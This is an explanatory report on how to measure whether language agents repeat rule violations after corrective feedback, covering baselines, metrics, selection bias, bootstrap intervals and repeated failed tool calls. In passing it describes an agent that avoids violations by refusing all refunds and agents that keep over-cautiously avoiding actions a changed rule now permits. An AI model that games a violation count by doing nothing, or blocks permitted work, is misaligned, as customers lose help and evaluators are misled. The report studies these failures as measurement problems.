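# Do language agents stop repeating a failure after being told about it? Measuring repeated violations when rules change

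## What it means for an agent to repeat a failure

A language agent is a language model that runs in a loop, taking actions through tools and reading the results before it acts again. Agents answer customers, write software and manage files. They also break rules, and a person or a program then points out the error. Researchers have begun to measure whether agents then repeat the same error. Their results depend a good deal on what they count as the same error and on how much the agent was told about it.

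Suppose a shop's customer-service agent needs a supervisor's approval for any refund above $100. A customer returns a pair of headphones, and the agent refunds $140 without asking anyone. The supervisor tells the agent that it needed approval. A week later, another customer returns headphones that cost $140. Some months after that, the shop changes the $100 limit.

The unapproved refund is a violation, an action that breaks a rule in force at that moment. Determining whether a violation has occurred requires a stated check, which here is whether the shop's records contain a refund above the threshold with no matching approval. The supervisor's message is feedback, which is anything the agent sees after a violation. The later case with the pair of headphones is an opportunity, a situation in which the agent could commit the same violation again.

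People who use agents already know the problem. Anthropic's documentation advises users of its coding agent, Claude Code, to add to the agent's instruction file when it makes the same mistake a second time. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a scheduled process that reviews past sessions for recurring mistakes, among other patterns, and rewrites the agent's stored memory accordingly. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of an emotional-support companion, nine of nineteen participants described corrections that did not last or had stopped correcting the system. Six reported that the companion took in their feedback, though one who saw an improvement had needed to correct it "two or three times".

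### Where a correction can go

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. The harness is an ordinary program. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) explains that it determines what the model sees, which tools the model may call and where the system keeps its records. In the shop, the harness puts the company's instructions and the customer's message into a prompt, passes the model's refund request to the payment system, and adds the payment system's reply to the conversation. One harness in the study by Barbaste and colleagues has about 100 lines of code, a single tool and a growing list of messages as its only memory, while another can carry knowledge from one session to the next.

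A session is one continuous conversation with an agent, and it may contain several tasks. When the session ends, the agent loses the conversation. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, observe that developers usually build and test agents to receive a task, finish it and reset. A supervisor's message can be kept in three places, which differ in how long the message lasts.

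It can stay in the current conversation, where it takes effect at once and disappears with the session.

A correction can go into stored text that the harness loads, or the agent looks up, in later sessions. This text can be an episode memory, which records what happened in one case ("refunded $140 for headphones, supervisor objected"), or a stored lesson, which is a general statement that the agent or its harness has drawn from one or more cases ("get approval for refunds above $100"). Claude Code, for example, starts each session with an empty context, then loads instruction files written by people and notes the model has written from earlier corrections. Anthropic warns that the model reads these as context and that nothing enforces them. A user who wants to block an action whatever the model decides has to install a hook, which is separate code that runs before the tool call.

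A correction can also go into the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Developers seldom do this for a single correction. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists the drawbacks: updating the weights requires training infrastructure, may erase old abilities, and calls for new evaluation and safety checks every time.

Other papers draw these lines slightly differently. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds the model's activations, its internal values while it processes a text, as another place where experience can persist. Papers also disagree about whether storing text counts as learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts an update to the harness's stored state, the weights, or both. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) objects that an agent which only writes notes begins every session with the same frozen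 weights, so its competence without the notes never changes. In practice, if the shop's agent loses its notes or fails to look them up, it is back to the state it was in when it refunded the headphones.

Where a correction is made has a measurable effect. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested personal agents that save a user's claims in their notes and then fail on later tasks because of them. When the user spent two turns retracting the claim in conversation, one agent's failure rate on later tasks in the same domain fell only from 36.3% to 33.6%. Two turns spent editing the notes cut that agent's overall failure rate from 35.3% to 29.9%, about the same as for an agent that had carried over no notes.

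### Four kinds of repetition

"It did it again" can describe four quite different events.

An agent may repeat a failed action within one task. Suppose the payment system rejects the $140 refund because it lacks an approval code, and the agent sends the identical request again. This is not a storage problem, since the rejected request and the error message are both still in the conversation. According to *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026), nearly every harness then adds the failed call and the error to the transcript word for word and asks the model to continue. Developers know that agents get stuck here, so they build in loop detectors and step limits.

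The agent may meet the same situation in a later session, as with the second pair of $140 headphones. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) measured something close to this by giving agents tasks they had previously got wrong, 185 mistakes in all, and then giving them the same tasks again. With a method that writes a lesson after each repair, 76.9% of repairs held at the second encounter and 67.3% at the third, compared with 52.4% and 42.9% for an agent that only retried. The agents had up to two full attempts at each encounter, so a repair could count as held even if the first attempt failed. The tasks were also identical each time, so an episode memory, such as a note reading "headphones, $140, ask first", would be enough to pass.

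The same rule may also apply to a case that looks different. A customer writes in Spanish about a torn coat that cost $260 and wants the money on a gift card. This request resembles the headphones case only in that the sum is above $100. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of case with coding agents. After an agent repaired a security flaw, the researchers gave it two tasks that invited the same type of flaw, one a variant of the original programming problem and the other from an unrelated problem. A low repeat rate on variants alone does not show whether an agent has learned the rule or only remembers the episode.

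Finally, the agent may continue its old behaviour after the rule has changed. If the shop raises its threshold to $200, an agent that still sends a $140 refund to the supervisor breaks no rule, but it wastes the supervisor's time and the customer's. This is needless avoidance, which means avoiding an action that the rule never forbade or no longer forbids. If the shop instead lowers the threshold to $50, an $80 refund that used to be allowed becomes a violation. The same outdated note causes either error, depending only on whether the threshold rises or falls. Ding and colleagues describe how a months-old summary can override fresh evidence simply because the memory search ranks it higher. It also matters whether someone tells the agent about the new threshold (an announced change) or leaves it to find out from results or by checking (a silent change).

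In all four cases, a count of repeats means little without a baseline for how often the same agent commits the violation when nobody has corrected it.

### Grades of being told

Feedback on a failure varies in how much information it gives the agent. The least informative is a bare error, such as "request declined" from the payment system. A failing test gives more detail, as when a nightly audit flags the transaction and shows which check it failed. A correction supplies the right action for the case ("you needed my approval for this refund"). The most informative message states the rule and its scope: refunds above $100 need approval before payment, for any goods and by any method of payment. Lack of information may explain a repeated violation after "request declined", but not after a full statement of the rule.

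Studies differ in what they tell the agent after a failure, and few compare the alternatives. Tablan and colleagues did so using simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, where the agent had to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. The agent attempted each of 97 tasks four times. In one condition, it learned after each attempt only whether it had succeeded, and had to write its own lesson. In the other, it also received the verified sequence of correct actions after a failed attempt. Averaged over the four rounds, the success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent without memory in the first condition and 2.6 times in the second. All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system they tested. The corrections also gave the agent the answers to tasks it was about to see again, so the results don't show whether corrections help in different situations.

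Guo and colleagues gave their coding agents the failing security tests without naming the flaw. In a separate comparison, they gave no feedback and instead varied the wording of advice that the agent read before starting work, so the advice was not a response to an earlier failure. It ranged from a one-line reminder, through the principles published by the software security organisation OWASP, to a description of the benchmark's own solution. The middle column of the table shows what each grade of advice would look like in the refund example.

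| Advice in the prompt | Equivalent for the refund agent | Runs with working but vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27.5% |
| One-line security reminder | "Be careful with refunds" | 25.3% |
| All 218 OWASP principles | The shop's entire handbook | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant principles | The handbook's page on payments | 23.3% |
| The principle restated for this class of code | "Refunds above $100 need approval, whatever the goods" | 16.7% |
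| Advice written for the task | "Check for approval before paying this $140" | 6.9% |
| Description of the reference solution | An account of how a colleague handled this refund | 8.1% |

The first three kinds of advice had no measurable effect. The first clear drop came when the advice named the class of cases to which the principle applies. The last two rows show a limit more than a remedy, since only someone who already knows the flaw in a particular task can write that advice. All the agents in this experiment ran on one model, and other models may need less help. Even so, the gap between 23.3% and 16.7% is a reason to report whether an agent was told the rule's scope as well as the rule.

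Outside the laboratory, agents mostly get little or vague feedback. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 38,992, under 4%, contained any feedback, and much of that was about as detailed as "wrong".

### Two early systems

*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) applied failure-driven reminding, an idea from 1980s artificial intelligence, to the language model GPT-3. The system answered questions and did not act through tools, but it kept corrections much as later agents do. When asked for a word similar to "good", GPT-3 answered "wood" because it interpreted "similar" as similar in sound. The model output its interpretation along with its answer, so a user could correct the interpretation without knowing the right answer. The system stored the question with the user's clarification, and added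 that clarification to the prompt when a similar question came up. On questions about word relations, the share that GPT-3 interpreted correctly rose from 37% to 98%. Ethical questions were harder because two situations can fall under one principle without sharing any vocabulary, and accuracy on them rose from 34.4% to 45.2%.

The design rests on the stated assumption that similar inputs produce similar errors, so the same feedback will correct them. The feedback came from a single simulated user who was honest, never gave a bad correction and never changed their mind.

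*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) used the model's own criticism instead of feedback from a user. After a failed attempt, the model read a record of its actions and a signal that it had failed, then wrote a short criticism of itself. The harness added the last one to three criticisms to the prompt for the next attempt at the same task. In a text-based household simulation, the agent eventually completed 130 of 134 tasks. The method assumes that a model can work out which of its actions was at fault from a bare failure signal, and the paper's other experiments show where this assumption fails. On 50 hard programming problems, the full method solved 68%, compared with 60% for the unaided model. Without the tests that told the agent whether its code worked, the score fell to 52% because the agent damaged correct programs. In an online-shopping simulation, the researchers stopped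 after four attempts because they saw no sign of improvement.

In one of the published self-criticisms, an agent that had failed to examine a mug under a desk lamp wrote that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it would go there first next time. It did, and succeeded. The note would be useless in any other room, but the experiment could not show this because the next attempt always took place in the same room.

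Later researchers have tested these assumptions. Guo and colleagues used unrelated problems to test whether a correction still works without surface similarity. Gumaan tested whether a record of a failure makes the failure less likely, and found that it made the failure more likely in small models when the record contained the failed action word for word. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* does not assume that the agent can always safely store what the user says.

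An unapproved refund looks the same in the shop's records whatever caused it, but the supervisor's message can fail to prevent one at five points. The model has to recognize that the message affects what it should do next. The agent or its harness has to store the message before the session closes. When the torn coat arrives, the agent has to apply the message to a case it didn't mention. The agent then has to obey the rule, which it may not do even if it can state the rule, especially when the customer is impatient. When the shop changes the threshold, the agent has to update what it stored.

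## How to measure repeated violations

To measure repetition, a researcher first needs a list of the opportunities that followed the feedback. Call their number n. At each opportunity, the stated check gives V = 1 if the agent breaks the rule then in force and V = 0 if it does not. The repeated-violation rate is the share of opportunities that end in a violation:

R = (V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ) / n

The baseline rate, B, is the same share for the same agent in the same situations, but without the earlier feedback. The avoidance gain is the difference between the two:

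G = B − R

Suppose the shop's agent handles 40 refunds above $100 after the supervisor's message and pays 12 of them without approval, so R is 30%. A copy of the agent that never received the message pays 18 of the same 40 without approval, so B is 45% and the gain, G, is 15 percentage points. A gain of zero means the message did not change the violation rate, and a gain equal to B means the agent never repeated the violation. If the feedback made the violation more likely, the gain is negative. Papers should report B as well as G, because a gain of four points nearly eliminates a violation with a 5% baseline but hardly affects one with a 50% baseline.

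### Names in use

The field has no standard measure. Guo and colleagues use the three quantities above, which they call recurrence rate, baseline incidence rate and retention gain. Other papers measure related quantities that are easy to confuse with these. The table includes measures from *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from recorded agent failures; *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026), which tests memory in long simulated physical tasks; and *MemArbiter* (2026), which proposes a way to choose what an agent's prompt contains at each decision.

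| Name | Used by | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence rate | Guo and colleagues | Share of later runs that contain the violation again |
| Failure avoidance rate | Huang and colleagues | Share of test cases in which the agent avoids the earlier failure (higher is better) |
| Failure repeat count | Huang and colleagues | Average number of times the failure reappears in the rest of the run |
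| Error recurrence rate | *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* | Whether a run contains a mistake that its history made avoidable, counted at most once per run |
| Failed-action repetition | *MemArbiter* | Share of failed actions that the agent repeats as its very next action |
| Exact repeat rate | Gumaan | Share of cases in which the model writes the failed call again, token for token |
| Perseverative response | Psychologists | A response that follows the old rule after the rule has changed |

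These measures can give different results for the same run. Suppose the agent sends a forbidden refund request, gets an error, looks up the order and sends the request again. Scoring the whole run gives one failure, a repeat count gives two, and checking only the action straight after an error gives none. The choice of measure can also change how models compare. In the text adventure games that Huang and colleagues used, two models with no means of learning between episodes avoided the target failure about equally often, in 30.1% and 31.3% of cases, but one repeated it 3.31 times per run on average and the other 1.74 times.

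The last term in the table comes from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. A person sorts cards by colour, shape or number, hears only "right" or "wrong", and has to notice when the examiner changes the rule without saying so. Psychologists count perseverative errors separately from perseverative responses, because a card can match on both colour and shape, so a perseverative response may still be correct by luck.

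### Why the baseline needs the same situations

The agent's overall violation rate is the wrong baseline for its repeat rate, because the situations in which the agent has already failed are harder than average.

An agent that has learned from correction can still have a repeat rate above its original violation rate. For example, suppose an uncorrected agent faces 100 refund situations. In 50 of them it has a 50% chance of breaking the rule, perhaps because the customer is furious, and in the other 50 it has a 10% chance. On a first pass it commits 25 + 5 = 30 violations, an overall rate of 30%. The supervisor comments on each violation, and the researcher presents those 30 situations again. An agent that has learned nothing will break the rule again in half of the 25 and a tenth of the 5, which makes 12.5 + 0.5 = 13 expected repeats, or 43% of 30. A repeat rate of 35% therefore indicates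 learning, with a gain of about 8 points, but a researcher who used 30% as the baseline would conclude that the supervisor had made things worse.

The general formula is short. If p is the chance of a violation in a situation, the first pass selects situations in proportion to p, and an agent that has learned nothing then fails again with chance p. Its expected repeat rate is the mean of p² divided by the mean of p, which equals

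mean(p) + variance(p) / mean(p)

In the example this is 0.30 + 0.04/0.30 = 0.43. The two rates agree only if every situation is equally hard.

A before-and-after comparison on the 30 selected situations errs in the other direction, by overstating the supervisor's effect. The agent failed in all 30 the first time, so its failure rate could fall from 100% to 43% by chance alone.

Experiments confirm that failures cluster this way. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) compared the mistakes of models reading text from screenshots with a simulated control in which errors occurred independently at the same rate. Two sizes of the model Qwen3-VL misread the same elements again far more often than in the control. When the smaller one misread a piece of text in two separate episodes, its wrong readings were identical 98.9% of the time, compared with 45.6% in the control. A model from another family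 showed a much smaller excess, partly because it misread most elements anyway.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, found the same pattern in mathematics and programming. They sampled answers independently, yet 47% of the model's wrong answers on a set of 500 mathematics problems repeated an earlier wrong answer. On a programming benchmark, about 78% of failed programs produced exactly the same failing test output as an earlier one. These repeats are not evidence about the model's memory or obedience, because it had no record of its earlier attempts.

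Guo and colleagues' agents had a baseline of 36.7% on variants of a problem they had repaired and 18.3% on unrelated problems with the same type of flaw. The average, 27.5%, would have been the wrong baseline for either set of problems.

Selection also makes stored lessons look more effective than they are. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that discarded a lesson after three uses unless at least half of the episodes that used it had succeeded. The agent's overall success rate was 22%. At that rate, a lesson with no effect has a 12% chance of two or more successes in three episodes, so the agent keeps some useless lessons, and all the lessons it keeps have good records.

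### Making the situation recur

The simplest method is to wait for the situation to recur in ordinary work. This keeps the test realistic, but opportunities may be rare, and the researcher cannot test a copy of the agent that never received the correction on the same customer and headphones.

Replaying the task solves that problem, since both copies start from the same point. On a long task, however, the agent may take another route and never reach the place where it went wrong. It may also pass because it recognises the task, so researchers sometimes write a new task that falls under the same rule. They then have to show that the uncorrected agent sometimes breaks the rule on the new task. If it never does, B is zero and no feedback can produce a gain. Suitable tasks can be hard to find even at the start of such an experiment. Guo and colleagues needed tasks on which all three of their agents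 wrote working but insecure code, and they found none for 5 of the benchmark's 17 flaw types.

A more controlled method is to record an episode, cut it just before the failure and let the agent continue from there. In the shop example, the researcher would restore the conversation to the point where the agent has looked up the $140 order but has not yet paid. Huang and colleagues cut their episodes this way because otherwise the agent might not face the same environment. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because the agent has to continue from a history that it may not have produced.

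Gumaan also gave all six models in the study the same failing actions. He created them by altering correct tool calls according to set rules, for example by dropping a required argument or writing a date the way a person would. If he had used each model's own mistakes, the larger models would have faced rarer and harder ones, and a comparison by size would partly have measured how hard the mistakes were.

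### Comparison arms

An arm without feedback supplies the baseline, but a gain over it could have causes other than what the feedback says, because any reprimand might make an agent more cautious and any added text changes the prompt. In a second arm, the agent should receive feedback about an unrelated violation, such as a supervisor's message about a late delivery notice. In a third, the prompt should include the refund rule from the start, before any violation, to measure how well the agent complies when it doesn't have to learn the rule from experience.

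Suppose the unapproved-refund rate is 43% with no feedback, 39% after the message about delivery notices, 20% after the message about refunds and 15% with the rule stated at the start. The refund message lowers the rate by 23 points, 4 of which could have come from any reprimand, and works almost as well as stating the rule in advance. If the rate were 40% even with the rule stated at the start, the agent would be bad at following this rule however it learned of it, and a high repeat rate would be poor evidence of forgetting. Zhao and colleagues observed such a case in a science simulation, where violations occurred in 70% of runs both with and without the rule in the prompt.

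Adding text to a prompt may do harm, and restating a rule may not help. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested a model on a long task in which it had to recognise codes it had already seen. The experiment compared a plain prompt with prompts that added an irrelevant block of text, a list of the codes seen so far, or a repeat of the rules. On one of the two machines that ran the experiment, the list cut the error rate to 0.23 times that of the plain prompt. With the rules repeated, the model made 8 errors in 56 steps, while the plain prompt it was compared with produced none. With the irrelevant text, the error rate was an estimated 1.2 times that of the plain prompt, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.1. Because that interval includes a doubling of errors, the paper withdrew an earlier statement that the irrelevant text did no harm.

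Within a single task, a failed action and its error message may affect the next attempt differently. To separate the two effects, Gumaan followed the same failed call with an error in one arm and, in another, with an acknowledgement that did not indicate whether the call had worked. Chen and colleagues kept the previous wrong answer in the prompt and varied only the feedback on it. Averaged over three benchmarks and two models, the rate of repeating that answer was 62.8% without feedback and 35.9% with it. These rates count only matches with the immediately preceding answer, whereas their 47% for independent samples counts matches with any earlier wrong answer, so the difference between them is not an avoidance gain.

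### What to divide by

A violation rate per action can mislead when violations end episodes early. In the science simulation that Zhao and colleagues used, uncorrected agents often made a fatal error within one or two steps. They took only 220 actions in 20 episodes, while agents with the rule enforced took 625. If both groups had committed 14 violations, the rate per action would have been 6.4% for the first group and 2.2% for the second. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the share of episodes with at least one violation. In their online-shopping simulation, where every episode had a limit of 15 steps and the groups took similar numbers of actions, the two measures led to the same conclusion.

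Rates per episode can make an agent that survives longer look worse, because it has more chances to break the rule. It is better to divide violations by the number of opportunities to break the rule when researchers can identify those opportunities. Otherwise, they can borrow a method from survival analysis and divide first violations by the number of steps taken up to that point, as *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* does for first errors.

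Some papers divide the number of repeated violations by failures instead of opportunities. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), a study of how models revise text after feedback, warns that repeats can make up a large share of a strong model's few failures even when the model rarely repeats itself. A model that fails 2 times in 100 opportunities, both times by repeating an old mistake, has a repeat share of 100% and a repeated-violation rate of 2%. *MemArbiter* addresses a related problem by comparing methods only on tasks that all of them failed at some point, and by weighting each task equally regardless of how many failures it contains. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out tasks that the better method never failed.

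A measure of repetition also needs a measure of completed work beside it, because an agent can reach a perfect score by doing nothing. If the shop's agent responds to the supervisor by refusing all refunds, it avoids violations without helping customers. Code has a similar loophole. Guo and colleagues count a violation only when a program works but is insecure, so an agent would appear to improve if its programs stopped working. For this reason, they also report the share of working programs. *LiveClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of assistant tasks, scores the calls that follow an error by whether the agent changed the arguments or switched tools, rather than retrying the same call or giving up.

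Exact matching also misses reworded repeats, such as a refund request with the same values in a different order. Gumaan parsed each call and sorted its named arguments before counting repeats. This mattered because one of his remedies blocked the exact text of a failed call, so any remaining repeats had to be reworded. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* accepts "sink" for "sink basin" but does not penalise an agent for trying a different object of the same type, since the agent may have confused two objects without repeating the mistake.

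Broader checks also introduce errors. Huang and colleagues used an automatic rule to decide whether an agent had avoided a failure. In cases where a person and a language model agreed, the rule matched their verdict 81.8% of the time. If a check catches a share s of real violations and wrongly flags a share f of permitted actions, the measured drop in the violation rate is (s − f) times the true drop. With s at 90% and f at 10%, a true drop of 20 points appears as 16. The error is worse if feedback changes how the agent words its violations. Suppose the true rate is 50% with and without feedback, but an exact match catches 90% of violations without feedback and only 60% with it. The measured rate falls by 15 points, from 45% to 30%, even though the true rate is unchanged.

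The check should also cover only the rule that the feedback was about. Zhao and colleagues applied their full set of rules to agents that could no longer break the rule under study, and counted 78 violations. All 78 were of a different rule, about looking around repeatedly, which the experiment had not changed.

### Repeated runs and clustered intervals

A language model's output is partly random, so an agent may follow a rule on one run and break it on the next. Even if the agent in the 100-situation example learned nothing, its repeat rate over the 30 situations would typically be about 9 points above or below 43%. A single pass through them therefore cannot establish a gain of 8 points. Guo and colleagues ran every later task five times in each arm and compared the arms task by task, so differences in task difficulty cancelled out.

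Five runs of one task give less information than single runs of five tasks. If a researcher runs each task m times and runs of the same task have correlation ρ, the effective number of independent runs is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 14 tasks, five runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 70 runs carry about as much information as 23 independent ones. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that standard errors that account for repeated sampling can be more than three times as large as the usual ones, a result it takes from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

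A cluster bootstrap gives a suitable interval without much theory. The researcher randomly draws as many tasks as the original set contains, with replacement, keeps all the runs from each drawn task, and recalculates the gain. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Gumaan used 10,000 resamples and limited the number of test items from any one task, since precision depends mainly on the number of tasks. Guo and colleagues resampled whole sequences of tasks, each beginning with one repaired failure.

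We can't conclude that feedback failed from a wide interval around zero, or that a correction lasted from a non-significant rise in violations. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* acknowledges that its own test of success, no significant rise in errors, was badly designed because having less data makes it easier to pass.

### Zero repeats in 74 exposures

*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes a deployment at Microsoft in which engineers turned accepted code-review comments into rules that agents loaded at the start of each session. Aggarwal and Ghalaty followed nine types of error, counted the sessions after each rule, and found no recurrences in 74 such exposures.

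The study observed no repeats in 74 exposures, but the true repeat rate could still be above zero. If the exposures were independent, the 95% upper bound on that rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/74), or about 4%. They were not independent, because they came from 11 sessions and each session counted once for every rule already in place, up to nine times. At most ten sessions came after the first rule. Using those ten sessions as the unit raises the upper bound on the share of sessions with a repeat to 26%.

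Many exposures may not have given the agent a chance to repeat an error. One error, for example, was disposing of a particular kind of network client, which an agent can only do while writing code that uses one. Aggarwal and Ghalaty list four of the 11 sessions as code generation, while others were code reviews or incident investigations. If only those four offered such a chance, the upper bound is 53%.

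The study also had no control group, as Aggarwal and Ghalaty acknowledge, so nobody knows how often these errors would have returned without the rules. If each exposure independently had a 5% chance of producing an error, an agent that had learned nothing would have only a 2% chance of making none in 74 exposures. If the error rate were 1%, that chance would be 48%. Aggarwal and Ghalaty suggest a better design, in which agents with and without the rules get the same stream of tasks, including some that naturally provoke the forbidden patterns.

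### Related failures without a baseline

*DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined an agent that added written lessons to its instructions as it worked through 500 financial problems. It failed on 142 of them. A language model described each error and its cause, and the researchers counted two failures as related if their descriptions had a similarity score above 0.8. By this criterion, 115 of the 142 failures (81%) were related to at least one later failure, and 73 to at least five. The paper concludes that adding a lesson does not necessarily prevent a related mistake.

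That conclusion holds, but the 81% is a percentage of failures, not a repeated-violation rate. It leaves out the later problems on which the agent could have made the same mistake but didn't. If a lesson worked nine times in ten, only the one repeated mistake would count.

The percentage also rises with the number of failures. On average, a failure in this run had about 70 later failures it could match. If any two descriptions had just a 4% chance of counting as related, regardless of what the agent had learned, about 82% of the failures would have at least one later match. Half the failures had five or more, which is more than this simple model predicts, so some kinds of error do seem to cluster. A set of problems with a few difficult themes would produce such clusters whether or not the lessons helped. Running the same 500 problems with lesson-writing switched off would provide the missing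 comparison, especially if the researchers also counted the problems where each type of error was likely.

### Scoring under changing rules

When a rule changes, the researcher keeps the same formulas but scores each opportunity against the rule in force at that moment. If a shop raises its refund approval threshold from $100 to $200, an unapproved $140 refund is a violation before the change but permitted afterward.

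After the threshold rises to $200, sending the $140 refund to the supervisor is needless avoidance. This needs a separate rate, calculated as the number of permitted actions the agent avoids divided by the number of situations in which the action was permitted. Suppose three agents each handle ten refunds of $260 and ten of $140 after the change.

| Agent | $260 refunds paid without approval | $140 refunds sent for approval |
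|---|---|---|
| Follows the new rule | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Still follows the old rule | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Ignores both rules | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Only refunds between the old and new thresholds show which rule an agent follows, so a test needs enough of them. If the shop lowers the threshold to $50 instead, an $80 refund falls in this range. A count of violations cannot distinguish the first agent from the second, and the $260 refunds cannot either, because both rules require approval for them.

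Needless avoidance also needs a baseline, because a cautious agent may ask the supervisor about $140 refunds even if it was never given a different threshold. The baseline should be a copy of the agent that has seen only the new rule.

The researcher should start counting repeats only after the agent's first feedback under the new rule. If the shop lowers the threshold without notice and the agent pays an $80 refund, the agent has broken the rule but not repeated a violation, because it has had no feedback on refunds of that size. An average over all later refunds would hide how quickly the agent adapts. An agent that errs only on the first two of 20 refunds appears to have learned, but its 10% error rate is the same as that of an agent that errs on two at random. The researcher should therefore report separate rates for the first opportunity after the change, the second, and so on.

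## Repeating a failed action within the same task

After the payment system rejects the agent's $140 refund for lack of an approval code, the next prompt is the first prompt plus the rejected request and its error message. Developers include the error message so that the model will try something else, but language models tend to copy text from their context, so seeing the rejected request may lead the model to repeat it. Gumaan measured which influence is stronger in small models.

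### Corrective gain

A model writes a call as a series of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of a call's tokens gives the chance that the model writes exactly that call. Gumaan took the logarithm of this chance before the attempt and again after the harness had recorded the failure:

C = log P(failed call, before the attempt) − log P(failed call, after the failure record)

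He calls C the corrective gain, which is positive if the record makes the failed call less likely and negative if it makes the call more likely. The avoidance gain compares how often agents break a rule, whereas C concerns the likelihood of one exact string. A researcher can calculate C without letting the agent act.

A negative C could mean that the model is copying the call or that it is misreading the error message. To separate these explanations, Gumaan used the neutral reply "Call recorded." in place of the error message. This splits the change into two terms:

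copying term = log P(failed call, after the neutral reply) − log P(failed call, before the attempt)

meaning term = log P(failed call, after the failure record) − log P(failed call, after the neutral reply)

The neutral reply cancels out when the terms are added, so their sum is −C. For the smallest model, the copying term was 21.7 and the meaning term was 2.2, so C was −23.9. A model that acted on the error message would have a strongly negative meaning term. Because "Call recorded." might sound mildly positive, Gumaan repeated the calculation with a reply that reported success and reached the same conclusion.

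He tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. Three of the models also repaired short Python programs and received the interpreter's real error messages. C was negative for every model in both settings. In the office it averaged −17.4 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), or about one nat per token, which multiplies the odds of each token by 2.8. The per-token average was nearly the same for program repair.

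Whole calls start from such tiny probabilities that these numbers are hard to interpret, so Gumaan added two simpler measures. First, he compared the probabilities of only four calls: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. Among these, the failed call's probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the failure record. Second, he checked how often the model would reproduce the failed call exactly under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. It would have done so in 0% of cases before the attempt and 19% after. The 19% is an average across models whose results varied widely. The smallest model repeated the call in 43% of cases, and two others never did.

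Copying accounted for 14.5 of the 17.4 nats, or 83%. The error message slightly raised the chance of a repeat in the office setting, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. In program repair it slightly lowered that chance, so the message did help the models there, but copying had a much larger effect.

Other variations also support the copying explanation. A longer error message that named the argument the model should have used made no measurable difference. Quoting the failed call inside the error message made a repeat more likely, and so did recording the same failure twice. The correct call also became more likely, by 4.3 nats, as one might expect if copying favours every similar call, but the failed call's increase was about 13 nats larger.

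### Four remedies

If most of the effect comes from the text of the failed call, a harness could leave that text out. Gumaan replaced the call with a short description of what went wrong. For the refund, this might read "attempt 1 failed: refund, approval code missing". This replacement removed 76% of the effect on C. A bare "attempt 1 failed" worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call, not from the wording of the description. An instruction not to repeat failed calls made no measurable difference to C.

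He then let one model, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, work through 24 office tasks with up to six steps each, using greedy decoding.

| What the harness does after a failure | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier failed call | Runs that end in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
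| Replaces the call with a description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Keeps the call but blocks its exact text | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Uses the description and the block together | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Deletes the call and the error | 80% | 67% | 33% |

To block a repeat of a failed call, the harness checks the model's output during generation and forbids the token that would complete the same string. Forbidding the first token would be simpler, but it would also block the corrected call, which usually begins the same way.

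The block stopped most repeats but didn't help the agent solve more tasks. In one run, the agent converted 88 kilometres to miles and tried to save the answer with a badly formed argument. The tool returned an error, and the agent sent the same call four more times. When that exact call was blocked, the agent kept the bad argument and added fragments of the error message to the call. Repetition was only one of this model's problems, as 18% of its actions were ordinary prose where the harness expected a tool call.

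By contrast, the instruction led to four more solved tasks, but its effect on repetition was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Gumaan offers no firm explanation, and 24 tasks are too few to support strong conclusions from either number.

### Why a clean retry repeats the failure

Deleting the failed call and its error restores the exact prompt that led to the failure. Under greedy decoding, the same prompt always produces the same output, so the agent makes the same call again. The measured 80% is close to the maximum of 83%. An agent that fails with the same call at all six steps scores five in six, because the first failure cannot be a repeat.

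With random sampling, the restored prompt could produce a different call, and Gumaan limits his claim accordingly. But sampling can still repeat a failure. When Chen and colleagues sampled answers independently, almost half of the wrong ones repeated an earlier wrong answer. Gumaan advises making the context after a failure differ from the context before it in some way other than adding the failed call.

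Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends the clean retry that did so badly here. In Yang's mathematical model, a task has T steps. Each step fails with probability ε₀ on the first attempt and with a higher probability ε₁ on any attempt made with an earlier failure in the context. An agent then completes a first attempt with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T and a later one with probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T. Its chance of success within K attempts is

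p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]

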